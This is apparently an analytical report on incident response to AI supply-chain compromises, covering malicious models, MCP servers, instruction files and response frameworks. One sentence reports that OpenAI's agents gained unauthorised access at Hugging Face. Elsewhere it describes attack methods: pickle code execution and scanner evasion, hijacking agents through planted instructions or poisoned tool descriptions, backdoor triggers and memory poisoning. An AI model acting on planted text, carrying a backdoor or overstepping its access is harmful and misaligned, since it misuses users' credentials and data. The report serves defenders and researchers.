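# Responding to AI supply-chain compromises: malicious models, malicious MCP servers and insecure development environments

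## What an AI supply-chain compromise is, and when it acts

An AI supply-chain compromise is a security breach that reaches an organisation through a part of an AI system that somebody else made. The part may be a model file, a software package, a connector that gives an AI agent access to a mailbox, or a page of written guidance for that agent. The user receives it through a channel they trust, but it was malicious from the start or someone tampered with it before it arrived. Attackers were planting malicious code in public software packages long before today's AI. AI systems add new kinds of parts, some of which contain no program code but still change what the system does.

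Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, removing and recovering from a security breach. People disagree about how far its established methods apply to these new parts. The answer depends largely on what the part is and when it does harm.

### From installation to the first answer

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and writes files and runs commands on a developer's machine. Suppose a developer sets one up on a laptop, with a model that runs locally, and asks it to explain an unfamiliar project.

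The agent program usually comes from a package registry, a public site such as npm or PyPI that distributes ready-made code. Packages depend on other packages, so one installation command can download code written by hundreds of strangers. Some packages also run their own scripts during installation.

The model comes from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. It arrives as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The folder also contains configuration files and the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. A developer who uses a company's model over the internet doesn't download it, and the weights stay on the company's computers.

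Next the developer adds some MCP servers, which give the agent tools and data. The developer may also add an agent skill, a downloadable package of instructions and scripts that gives the agent a new ability. Then the developer opens the project. Many projects contain an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads as guidance when it starts work. If the project is a copy of a public repository, a stranger may have written that file too.

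The developer types a question only now. The agent program has already assembled a long text from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, usually a short description of each skill, and the instruction file. It adds the question at the end, the chat template formats the whole text, and the model produces its first answer. Other people wrote far more of that text than the developer did.

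### MCP servers and their permissions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A client inside the host maintains the connection to one server. The server is a program that offers tools, which are functions the model can call, as well as data and reusable prompts. When it connects, the server registers each tool with a name, a free-text description and a specification of the inputs. The host passes all this to the model, which chooses a tool by reading the descriptions, but the protocol does not check what a description contains.

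Some MCP servers run on remote machines, but many run on the developer's own laptop as local programs that exchange text with the host. Unless someone has confined it, a local server runs with the rights of the account that started it, so it can read that account's files and keys and open network connections even if the model never calls one of its tools. A remote server does not get this access to the laptop. It has whatever access the user granted it, for instance to a mailbox, and receives whatever data the agent sends.

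Either kind can also use the agent's permissions by supplying text that steers the agent. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, describes models that modify files, send emails and call cloud services with the privileges of the user who deployed them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a GitHub tool whose metadata an attacker crafts so that the tool's output suggests follow-up actions. Confining the server process would not prevent this attack, because the agent performs those actions with its own authorised credentials.

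### The definitions in use

The most detailed catalogue is *ATLAS* (2026), a public list of attack techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. Its entry on AI supply chain compromise covers attackers who gain initial access to a system through the parts of the supply chain unique to AI. The entry has six subtypes: hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries (stores of ready-to-run software images) and, since March 2026, the tools of AI agents. MITRE grades the maturity of software, data, models and agent tools as "realized", container registries as "demonstrated" and hardware as only "feasible". Instruction files fall, somewhat awkwardly, under the configuration files of AI software.

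MITRE has a separate entry for a variant called *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, in which an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it, and then pushes a malicious update. This works because organisations tend to examine a component most closely when they first consider it.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two lists of leading risks, one for applications that use large language models and one for agents. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* is the older and broader treatment. It covers tampered models but also outdated components, unsuitable licences and unclear privacy terms, which are fair concerns for someone building an application but hardly security breaches. OWASP (2026) has since replaced that edition, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that supply chain risk fell from third to fourth.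 According to Invicti, a community vote made up three-quarters of the weighting, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases made up the rest. These databases mostly record flaws in legitimate software and may well omit malicious uploads that a hub quietly deletes, so the drop of one place is weak evidence about how common such uploads are.

OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools (OWASP, 2025). Its supply chain entry, as quoted in the newsletter Angles of Attack, includes weights, tools, plug-ins, datasets, other agents, MCP interfaces, registries and update channels. Snyk's teaching page *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* adds prompt templates and parts that someone modified during delivery. According to the newsletter, the list for language models concentrates on static dependencies, whereas agents pick up parts while they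 run. An inventory made at installation may therefore miss the part that caused an incident.

Shen and colleagues identify 38 threats to MCP systems and group them by the remedy each requires. The threats in one group, "Identity, Trust & Supply Chain", arise because MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so trust depends on a web address or a local file path. This group includes impersonated servers and rug pulls, but also ordinary programming errors in non-malicious servers. Poisoned tool descriptions belong to another group because the remedy is to filter text, so a single malicious server can fall into both groups. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with OWASP's list for agents, where scenarios that involve packages appear in all ten categories.

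### A working test

The definitions differ, but they share three conditions that a responder can use as a test. The component came from outside the organisation, it was malicious or someone had altered it before it arrived, and it came through a channel the user trusted, such as a registry, a hub, a vendor's update service or a repository the developer chose to copy.

Each of these conditions affects the response. If a part came from outside, other people probably have it too, and somebody upstream may be able to withdraw it. If it was hostile on arrival, responders have to remove it, whereas a merely defective part can stay once someone has repaired it. If a trusted channel delivered it, reinstalling from that channel may bring it back.

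"Arrival" should be read broadly to include every update, which is how a rug pull passes the test. A remote MCP server sends its tool descriptions again each time a client fetches them. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) points out that the server's operator can change these descriptions after the user has approved them, and that the client has no built-in mechanism to detect the change.

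A legitimate MCP server with an unpatched security hole does not meet this definition of a supply-chain compromise, because nobody tampered with it, though OWASP's 2025 entry would count it. The right response is to patch the server and check whether anyone has exploited the hole. A vulnerability and a compromise can be closely linked. Shen and colleagues mention a flaw in mcp-remote, a client package present in hundreds of thousands of developer environments, that allowed a malicious server to run commands on the client's machine by supplying a crafted web address during login. The package was legitimate and needed a patch, but a server published to exploit it would be a supply-chain compromise if the victim had found that server through a trusted channel.

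A hostile web page that an agent reads during a task is harder to classify. It is malicious and comes from outside, but nobody adopted it as part of the system. Shen and colleagues and Narayan and colleagues both treat instructions planted this way as a separate kind of attack. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) more broadly counts whatever an agent gathers while it runs as part of a "runtime supply chain". This view has some merit, since a model cannot reliably distinguish information from commands, however the text reached it. But it also makes every search result a supplier. Because a web page leaves no installed part behind, the term is then no longer useful to someone who must decide what to remove.

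That can change during an attack. Narayan and colleagues recount a case, documented by the researcher Johann Rehberger, in which planted instructions took over GitHub Copilot and made it write a malicious entry into the MCP configuration of a second agent, Claude Code, which loaded the entry at its next start. Because no trusted channel delivered the entry, this is strictly an ordinary intrusion that left malicious configuration behind, but the clean-up is much the same as for a malicious server. The same hostile instructions do count as a supply-chain compromise if they arrive in an instruction file in a repository the developer deliberately copied, because the agent takes such a file as guidance by design.

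Lookalikes also meet the test, because it concerns trust in the channel. OWASP describes a scenario in which an attacker exploits the withdrawal of a popular model, WizardLM, by publishing a fake with the same name that contains malware. A user who downloads it has no reason to trust the publisher but does trust the hub. According to *Package Security Problems for AI Agents*, agents make this confusion easier because they look up package names automatically, without a human checking the spelling.

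A leaked key is not part of the system, and MITRE lists the abuse of stolen credentials as a separate technique. However, a leaked key often results from a supply-chain compromise or enables one. A malicious package may steal the key, or an attacker may use a stolen key to replace a model that others download. In the second case, the publisher has an account breach and everyone downstream has a supply-chain compromise.

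### Why an insecure development environment is usually the way in

A development environment consists of the developer's machine, the editor, the coding agent and the systems that build and test the code. It is insecure when, for example, the agent can run any command without approval, or when long-lived passwords are stored in files that every program can read. These weaknesses contain nothing malicious and can exist for years without a breach.

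Insecure settings affect whether a hostile part gets in and how much damage it then does. The same poisoned instruction file may produce only a strange answer on a laptop where the agent needs approval for each command, but lead to a stolen cloud account on one where it does not. Finding the weak setting therefore does not identify the cause, and if a responder removes the hostile part without fixing the setting, the environment remains exposed to the next one.

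Sometimes the development environment itself is the outside part. A tampered editor extension or a malicious update to a coding agent meets every condition of the test. MITRE cites one such incident, involving Amazon's Q Developer extension, among its examples of attackers compromising legitimate packages.

### Three moments of action

The kind of part matters less to a responder than the moment at which it acts, because that determines what evidence exists.

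Some parts run code when somebody installs, loads or launches them. Installation scripts do this, as do local MCP servers when they start and certain model files when they load. MITRE notes that loading a model often requires executing code saved in the file. The code can do all its harm before anyone types a prompt, and the part may keep working normally afterwards, giving the user no reason for suspicion. Responders can examine familiar traces: the package manager's records of exact versions, new processes and the programs that started them, the files those processes opened, and the network connections they made. They can also check whether other machines have the same file by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Switching off the AI model does not stop this kind of code, because it runs without the model.

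Other parts act through text placed before the user's words in the model's context, the material it reads before answering. Tool descriptions, skills, instruction files and chat templates can all carry such text. The attack may start no new process and exploit no software flaw. MITRE notes, in an entry last revised in July 2026, that an attacker can alter the model's context, its outputs or an agent's actions by using functions that the software running the model supports on purpose.

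How much of this a responder can see depends heavily on what was recorded. Instruction files and chat templates are on disk, where anyone can read them, but templates can contain conditions, so one test prompt with a harmless result proves little. The operator of a remote tool can restore a clean description before the investigation begins. Shen and colleagues observe that most monitoring systems do not capture tool descriptions, and Narayan and colleagues add that the MCP specification does not require tool calls to be logged. Unless the host application kept the full text that the model received, the responder has to work backwards from the agent's actions, each of which may look legitimate on its own.

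The remaining possibility is behaviour that lies dormant in the weights. An attacker trains backdoored weights so that the model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears, such as a particular phrase in a request. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks partly by timing and puts those that have their payload in weights or training data, or have no discrete payload, in a separate class. Such a payload can arrive weeks before it acts, and until then there is no suspicious process or text. A hash can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher left it free of backdoors. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" for which static inspection offers little assurance. After the trigger has appeared, the best evidence is a log of the model's inputs and outputs, if one exists.

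Chu concludes that none of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks with this kind of delay. That looks too strong, since the same survey describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight ways to plant a backdoor. A single author also did all the sorting. Chu's broader observation that classifying attacks by type alone misses delayed ones does not depend on those counts.

One download can act at several of these moments. A model folder may contain a file that runs code when loaded, a chat template with planted instructions, and weights with a backdoor, so finding one does not rule out the others. A local MCP server runs code on launch and supplies tool descriptions minutes later.

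### The incident response life cycle

Organisations that handle security breaches usually follow a set order of work. In the United States, the standard reference is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-61 revision 3 to replace its 2012 guide.

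The guide defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update. An incident, which deserves a response, is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or the organisation's security rules. One of the guide's examples is an attacker compromising a vendor's software, which then reaches customers, so the definition covers supply-chain compromises. A forbidden setting on a developer's laptop can also be an incident, because it breaches policy, even if no malicious component ever reaches the laptop.

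The 2012 guide described a cycle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and usually over within a day or two, so a separate team could handle them from start to finish. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new guide spreads the work over six functions of everyday security management. The table shows how the phases correspond to the functions, using a malicious package as an example.

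| Phase in the 2012 guide | Main functions in the 2025 guide | With a malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Settle who may disconnect a developer's machine; keep a list of installed packages; limit the keys on each machine |
| Detection and analysis | Detect | Notice an unexplained network connection and trace it to the package |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | Isolate the machine, revoke its keys, remove the package, rebuild from clean copies |
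| Post-incident activity | Improvement, a category within Identify | Change how the organisation approves new packages |

Containment stops a breach from spreading or doing more damage before its cause is removed, and eradication removes the cause. Revoking a key makes it stop working. Issuing a new key does not by itself revoke the old one, so a thief can go on using it. For improvement, responders now pass on each lesson as soon as they learn it, even during recovery, instead of waiting until the end.

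Responding to a compromise involves people well beyond the security team, including outside providers. Managers may have to approve shutting down an important service, lawyers advise on duties to notify, and system owners know which parts of a system the business needs most. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all its customers. A model hub or package registry is in a similar position with its downloads.

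The guide contains few technical instructions because Nelson and colleagues judge that the details of response change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for one fixed document to cover. They advise organisations to consider writing procedures for the most common kinds of incident. Many organisations write these as playbooks, which set out the steps for a given scenario. Nelson and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether a poisoned tool description or a backdoored model needs its own playbook.

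## Three views on how to respond

Organisations making that decision get conflicting advice. Some specialists regard AI supply-chain compromises as ordinary malware and credential theft, which existing procedures already cover. Others want separate procedures for models and agents, and three bodies published frameworks for AI incidents between July 2025 and January 2026. One could also argue that any response comes too late, so most of the effort belongs with model hubs, package registries and publishers. These views are not strictly incompatible, but each implies a different way to spend a limited security budget.

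### The case for ordinary response

Suppose a developer installs a coding agent that comes with a malicious package. The package's installation script copies the cloud keys on the laptop and sends them to an attacker. The responders follow the usual steps of containment, removal and recovery, as they would if the package had been a charting library. The theft did not involve a model, and the clean-up requires no knowledge of how models work. Responders can treat a local MCP server that steals files at launch, or a model file that runs hostile code when it loads, in much the same way.

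Attackers' behaviour seems to support this view. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which two editors compiled with input from 23 experts, cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model. The simpler methods are cheaper and more reliable, and nobody has yet used the sophisticated attacks on a large scale. There is a lot of research on attacks against AI, but relatively few documented incidents in real operations. A small security team could reasonably conclude that it should get faster at revoking keys before it learns to inspect model weights.

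However, the finding has limits. Supply-chain compromise is itself one of the methods attackers prefer, so the studies give reason to expect malicious components, but they don't show whether those components will steal keys with ordinary code or steer an agent with planted text. Hiding a sentence in a tool description also isn't a sophisticated attack in the sense used in the studies, because anyone can do it with almost no effort. And the studies are old for this purpose, since MCP dates only from November 2024. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves want organisations to prepare for attacks on models and agents, even though these attacks are uncommon, because the potential harm is high and an agent's autonomy may amplify it.

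Some practitioners have nonetheless built their methods on ordinary incident response. According to ocholuo's *Methodology for incident response on Gen-AI workloads*, the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents advises them to keep following the company's general response guide when an incident involves generative AI. The team supplements the guide with seven elements to consider when assessing such an incident.

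The *AI Incident Response Playbook* from the security vendor Polygraf AI assigns a poisoned model, library or pipeline component to "standard supply-chain IR", plus a check on where the model came from. Its example is a March 2026 incident involving the software packages LiteLLM and Trivy, in which a dependency not pinned to an exact version led to the compromise of a build system. The playbook puts hijacked agents in a separate class, which responders contain by quickly revoking the agent's tool access and service credentials. A malicious MCP server belongs in both classes because it can steal files and also hijack the agent.

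A more theoretical argument also supports ordinary response. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, several researchers want to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. If the operating system stops an agent from reading the file that holds the keys, it matters much less that a poisoned tool description contains an instruction to read it. An agent that misuses its access then resembles any other compromised program, which security teams have decades of experience handling.

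Researchers call this difficulty the semantic gap. A log may record that something clicked on a region of a web page, while the investigator needs to know that the agent approved a payment. Pustozerova and colleagues think established reporting methods might work for agents if software translated low-level events into meaningful ones, but they describe this as an open problem.

### The case for separate procedures

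*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), by four consultants at Deloitte Italy, says that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems and a policy on acceptable use. Far fewer know what they would do if an attacker compromised one of those systems, although most security teams have mature playbooks for ransomware and email fraud.

The case for separate procedures depends on showing that the ransomware playbook would not work as well, and the best argument for this concerns evidence. Investigators ordinarily establish which programs ran and what those programs accessed. When someone has hijacked an agent, investigators also need to know what the model had read, and that text may exist only for a moment. Pustozerova and colleagues want organisations to store the full context in a tamper-evident form, along with the agent's messages, its reasoning,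 and everything it read from or wrote to its memory.

They also want records of how much freedom the agent had, both by design and in practice. For example, if an agent wrote code that exposed private data, it matters whether a person pressed "approve" before the code went live. They want the records to show which tools the agent used, as distinct from those it could have used, and the identity under which it made each call. An agent may act with its user's permissions or with its own account, and responders need to know which in order to cut off the right access.

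These details matter in supply-chain compromises because an agent's tool call may do harm either when the tool is malicious or when planted text has hijacked the agent and the tool itself is sound. The log entry can look the same in both cases. Responders have to remove a malicious tool, but if the agent was hijacked, they should keep the tool and look for the source of the text.

Complying with the law won't necessarily produce such records. The European Union's AI Act requires logs throughout the life of high-risk systems, and operators have to keep them for at least six months. These requirements apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents, and that six months may pass before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. However,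 keeping full logs takes up storage and means retaining personal data and trade secrets. How much to record, and for how long, is an open research question.

### What the frameworks prescribe

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is the most detailed of the three frameworks. The coalition is an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS, with editors from companies such as Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) came out in July, three months before the coalition's framework, and is for security practitioners without deep knowledge of generative AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed in January 2026 with the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), where AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System.

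All three bodies build on the NIST life cycle, and none proposes to replace ordinary incident response. The coalition and OWASP cover only what is specific to AI, and Japan's institute calls its proposal an extension of existing frameworks. Organisations are meant to use any of these documents alongside a general guide, which may cover steps that the document omits.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to prepare for incidents by keeping inventories of their datasets, model files, prompts and dependencies, deciding who may put new weights into service, and setting deadlines for disclosing supply-chain compromises. Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, tools and packages in an AI system. The institute cautions that such a list helps to trace where the parts came from but does not directly cover how the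 system behaves while it runs.

Because a model generally does not give exactly the same output twice, even for the same input, the coalition says investigators can't count on re-running a prompt to find out what happened. They need the original prompts, settings and raw outputs. The coalition's list of things to log includes the model's name and version, which can reveal that someone has swapped the model, as well as every tool call and the MCP messages.

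Its advice on containment depends on how the system is built:

- For a plain language model, responders filter inputs and outputs more strictly and reduce the randomness of the answers.
- If the system has a memory, they reset it and isolate the affected sessions.
- If it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it looks up documents and adds them to the model's context, they quarantine the source of the documents.
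- If it is an agent, they disable its tools and cut back its permissions.

Before doing any of this, responders should make forensic copies, including of the weights. Afterwards, they roll back to a secure version of the model or retrain from a trusted starting point, and test the result before returning it to service.

Japan's AI Safety Institute bases its advice on two qualities. Observability is how well people can monitor what an AI system does and why, and controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage. A team that can stop a system but can't see the cause tends to shut down far more than necessary. The institute wants responders to be able to act on the smallest unit they can, such as by replacing a tampered model with another version or cutting one outside connection while the rest keeps running. In its longer-term plan, an "AI as an Incident Judge" infers the cause and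 selects the narrowest containment.

The institute justifies this partly by claiming that AI updates itself during operation. That is an overstatement for most deployed language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. But memories, retrieved documents and tool descriptions do change, which is enough to support its point about observability.

Acting on the smallest unit is more questionable in a supply-chain compromise than with a contaminated document, which does nothing once the system can no longer retrieve it. Malicious code may have copied keys and installed other programs before anyone disconnects the component it came in, so the usual practice of isolating the whole machine is safer. The automated judge would also have weaknesses. The coalition warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and recommends running them in isolated environments.

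### The sample playbooks and their gaps

The Coalition for Secure AI provides six sample playbooks in a machine-readable format, so software can carry out some of the steps. The table shows what each contains.

| Sample playbook | What sets it off | Containment | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Anomalies in a dataset | None | A person judges whether poisoning is likely |
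| Prompt injection | Hostile text in a user's input, a retrieved document or an agent's configuration | Suspend the session or take the agent offline | Filter the document, alert the security team, log the incident |
| Memory injection (MINJA) | Suspicious new entries in an agent's memory | Isolate the session and the affected memory | Delete or relabel entries; retrain or reset the agent if necessary |
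| Poison-RAG | Misleading tags on items in a search index | Remove the item from the index | Correct the tags, rebuild the index |
| Cloud credential abuse | Unusual activity in a cloud account | Isolate the server, disable its keys | Narrow permissions, audit access, notify regulators and customers |
| AgentPoison | Unusual patterns in memory or retrieval | Isolate the suspect records | Purge the records, reset the agent if necessary |

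None of the six is for a malicious model download, a malicious MCP server or an insecure development environment. The coalition mentions all these areas elsewhere, but mostly in passing. Its list of model incidents includes a one-line description of backdoors. Its entry on attacks against software libraries gives the example of someone exploiting vulnerabilities in legitimate code, not of a library that was malicious when installed. The coalition also recommends monitoring MCP messages for hijacked sessions, tampered context and unauthorised changes to prompts, and preserving logs of an agent's interactions with MCP servers. A responder who followed this advice would have a record of what a malicious server did, but no sequence of steps for dealing with the server.

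The prompt injection playbook comes closest. If the hostile text is in the agent's configuration, responders take the agent offline and start a security review. The remaining steps are to alert the security team and add an entry to a log. The playbook has no step for tracing the file or server that supplied the text, searching other machines for it, or revoking the agent's keys.

For those keys, a responder would do better with the playbook on cloud credential abuse. It corresponds to the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One, in which a former employee of Amazon's cloud business exploited a misconfigured firewall, obtained temporary credentials and took personal data on more than 106 million people. The breach involved no AI system, but its playbook is the only one of the six in which responders disable keys and notify customers, and a package that steals keys would require both.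 This is a good illustration of the case for ordinary response.

The coalition's other four case studies come from academic demonstrations of attacks, which fits the remark by Pustozerova and colleagues that few incidents have been documented. A demonstration can show that an attack works, but it is a poorer guide to the steps responders will need, because the researchers did not have to clean up a working company's systems afterwards.

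OWASP (2025) gives supply chains more room, devoting one part of its guide to attacks on AI systems, another to attacks on supply chains and a third to attacks on outside model providers. Each part covers detection, containment, removal, recovery and what to do afterwards. SectigoStore's *4 Key SMB Takeaways from OWASP’s GenAI Security Incident Response Guide* condenses the supply-chain advice for small businesses to digitally signing whatever can be signed, generating AI bills of materials, protecting connections to outside services and monitoring dependencies. Most of this work is done before an incident. SectigoStore sells digital certificates, which may partly explain the prominence of signing. The OWASP guide is five months older than OWASP's list of risks for agents and predates all the agent incidents of 2026.

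Japan's AI Safety Institute illustrates its approach with three hypothetical incidents. In the first, a planning agent reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions, and a warehouse starts shipping goods in the middle of the night. In the second, a company fine-tunes a model on wrongly labelled data. In the third, an attacker alters an FAQ, and a call-centre system promises free returns to everyone.

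The scenarios illustrate well how hard it can be to trace an incident through a supply chain. The model's developer insists that the model worked normally, the company that adapted it also finds nothing unusual, and the customer never learns the cause. But none of the three scenarios begins with a malicious download, an MCP server or a developer's machine, and the institute leaves detailed procedures to later guides.

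The institute notes in its terminology that responders often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and discover the connection with AI only when they analyse the cause. If so, a team can't choose between an ordinary playbook and an AI playbook at the outset. It has to start with the ordinary one, and it needs a separate procedure for recognising when the ordinary steps are no longer enough.

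### How response playbooks came third in a ranking

Advocates of separate procedures can also cite a ranking by experts. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank the development of response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Their formula for a project's score is:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

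Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated importance at a workshop, and seven others rated effort. The researchers counted existing efforts by searching public sources, then added one for the new project because they assumed that all efforts towards a goal share the credit equally.

The experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging. With fourteen experts, changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises the average by more than six points. Response playbooks averaged 11.50, the second-lowest score of the 20 projects for which the researchers report figures. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI had the highest average, 46.89.

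Playbooks did well on cost-effectiveness because their divisor, effort multiplied by the count of efforts, was so small. Their score was 1.00, so the divisor was about 11.5. For permission frameworks for agents, which scored 46.00 on importance, the divisor was more than a thousand. Playbooks came fourth on the raw scores but moved up in the published table because it leaves out auditing protocols, which already appear in the list of the most important priorities.

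Playbooks therefore rank where they do because of a low estimate of effort, a low count of existing efforts or both, not because of their importance. The count is open to question, since Gekker and colleagues note in their chapter on the subject that numerous efforts to improve AI incident response already exist. They counted only efforts aimed specifically at a priority and large enough to make substantial progress on it, and they acknowledge that they may have missed private work. An undercount would make the score for playbooks too high.

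Their own position on separate procedures is moderate. They think established practice already covers data leaks and privacy breaches but largely not attacks on a model's integrity. They want playbooks to differ by role. A company that only uses a model may have to disable an application and coordinate with the provider, while the provider may have to isolate the model, freeze further training or return to an earlier version. However, the agenda is mainly about the most advanced AI systems, and a developer who has installed a malicious package may have no provider to call.

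### The case for acting upstream

If 2,000 people download a malicious model before anyone notices, each of them has to discover the problem, investigate it and clean up separately. The hub could have spared them all this work by blocking the upload. Package registries can do the same by blocking malicious packages, and publishers can by keeping attackers out of their accounts.

Many of the 2,000 will have no security team, and a better playbook won't help a firm that has nobody to follow it. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey of small and medium-sized businesses in which few had set up procedures for security emergencies.

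Timing strengthens the argument, because a component that runs code at installation can send off a file within seconds, and responders can't get that file back. They can still revoke a stolen key before the attacker uses it, but they have no similar remedy for a stolen customer database.

Hubs and registries also see more than any single user does. The institute in Japan warns that AI-specific weaknesses may spread as models are distributed, so that no single organisation can see the full extent of the problem from its own observations. A hub can withdraw a file for everyone at once and compare suspicious uploads. Registries can vet what they list, and publishers can sign their models so that users can detect a substituted one.

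The response frameworks make little use of this position. The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibilities between providers, who develop or host models and agents, and consumers, who build on them. It assigns no tasks to hubs or registries.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave some indirect support to work beyond individual organisations. They rated the importance of better infrastructure for sharing incident information at 37.89, more than three times the figure for response playbooks. But its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.08, so the estimated effort, the number of existing efforts or both must have been far higher than for playbooks. Sharing warnings also differs from vetting uploads, although both depend on someone who can see across many organisations.

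The upstream argument is weakest where the harmful part never passes through a hub in its final form. The operator of a remote MCP server can change it after a registry has approved it. An instruction file may sit in an ordinary code repository that no one would think to scan for malicious instructions written in English. Inspecting a model's weights also gives little assurance that they are free of backdoors. Hubs are themselves targets. In one incident, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access at Hugging Face. Deleting a malicious file from a hub protects future users but may remove the copy that investigators need.

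The claim that response comes too late is also true of only some components, such as code that steals data at installation. A competent responder may still have weeks to prevent all of the harm from backdoored weights that wait for a trigger, or from a planted instruction that no agent has read yet.

### Four questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that can differ from one kind of component to another. The first is whether existing tools can detect the compromise. Security software already monitors processes, files and network connections, and may well flag a script that reads a key file and contacts an unknown server. Agents are harder to monitor, according to Japan's AI Safety Institute, because conventional detection relies on engineers specifying in advance what a system should log and what counts as abnormal, while an agent may use different data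 and services each time it runs.

Detection can also be partial. A cloud provider may notice someone using a stolen key from an unusual place but have no sign of how the thief obtained it. Responders can then start containment by ordinary means, but they still have to find the component that leaked the key.

Removing a malicious package normally ends the compromise if someone catches it before it has run. Removing a component may not be enough if it has already altered something that stays behind, such as an agent's configuration or memory. In the AgentPoison experiments, which the Coalition for Secure AI summarises, researchers planted records in the memory or knowledge base of three agents, and a hidden trigger in a request caused the agent to retrieve them. The attack achieved its goal in at least 63 per cent of cases and reduced performance on normal requests by at most 1 per cent. The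 researchers had not changed the model, so replacing it would have left the attack in place. This is a point in favour of separate procedures, since an ordinary checklist is unlikely to include an agent's memory.

Supporters of ordinary response rely heavily on replacing credentials, which ends the compromise if the attacker gained only keys and the responders revoke the old ones. This step fails if the malicious component is still on the machine, because the component can steal the new keys too. It also fails if an agent is following planted instructions, because the new credentials are as useful to the attacker as the old ones. A new key doesn't undo what the attacker did with the old one. If the attacker published a tampered package under the victim's name, other organisations now have a compromise that the victim can't end alone.

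The last question is whether anyone can find and notify every affected user. A company can search its own computers for a known file, but a model hub may have download counts and no record of who downloaded the model. The attacker may have the only complete list of a malicious MCP server's users. Legal reporting duties help only partly. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, so it does not cover a hostile component that has not yet caused any.

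Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet, because a detailed report can expose personal data and trade secrets. Gekker and colleagues find that when one organisation discovers a failure, others often do not learn of it until it happens again. In that case, even an excellent response inside one company leaves every other copy in use, and stricter controls on the hub protect only people who have not yet downloaded the component.

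## Model files that run code when loaded

Downloaded models are a good test of whether existing tools can detect a compromise, because hubs have scanned models for years and researchers have published analyses of several attacks. Weights do nothing until a program reads them, so an attacker who wants to run code uses the file format that packages them or another file in the model's folder.

### Pickle files

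When developers share a model, their software saves the objects it holds in memory as a file, and the recipient's software rebuilds them. Pickle, a built-in Python format for this, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these instructions can import functions from elsewhere on the machine and others can call them.

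An attack needs only two such instructions. One imports a function that passes commands to the operating system, and a later one calls that function with the attacker's command. Both run while the model is loading, with the permissions of the person who opened it. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

Pickle is still in use, although safer formats exist. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3 per cent). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face scans such files with PickleScan, which mainly checks the names of the functions a pickle imports.

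In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described a way past this check and named it nullifAI. It had found two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were broken, so PickleScan could not scan them properly. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file in order, so it could still run code that came before the damage. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, two other scanners on the hub found no problem, and PickleScan apparently did not recognise the files as pickles. The models looked more like a test of the method than a real attack.

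Hub scanners were still missing simple attacks a year later. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported a pickle that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. The file had been on the hub for three days and had been downloaded 108 times, and every scanner either showed "No issue" or had not finished. The file size alone was reason for suspicion, because the pickle was 10.2 kilobytes and the weights of a real language model take up at least hundreds of megabytes.

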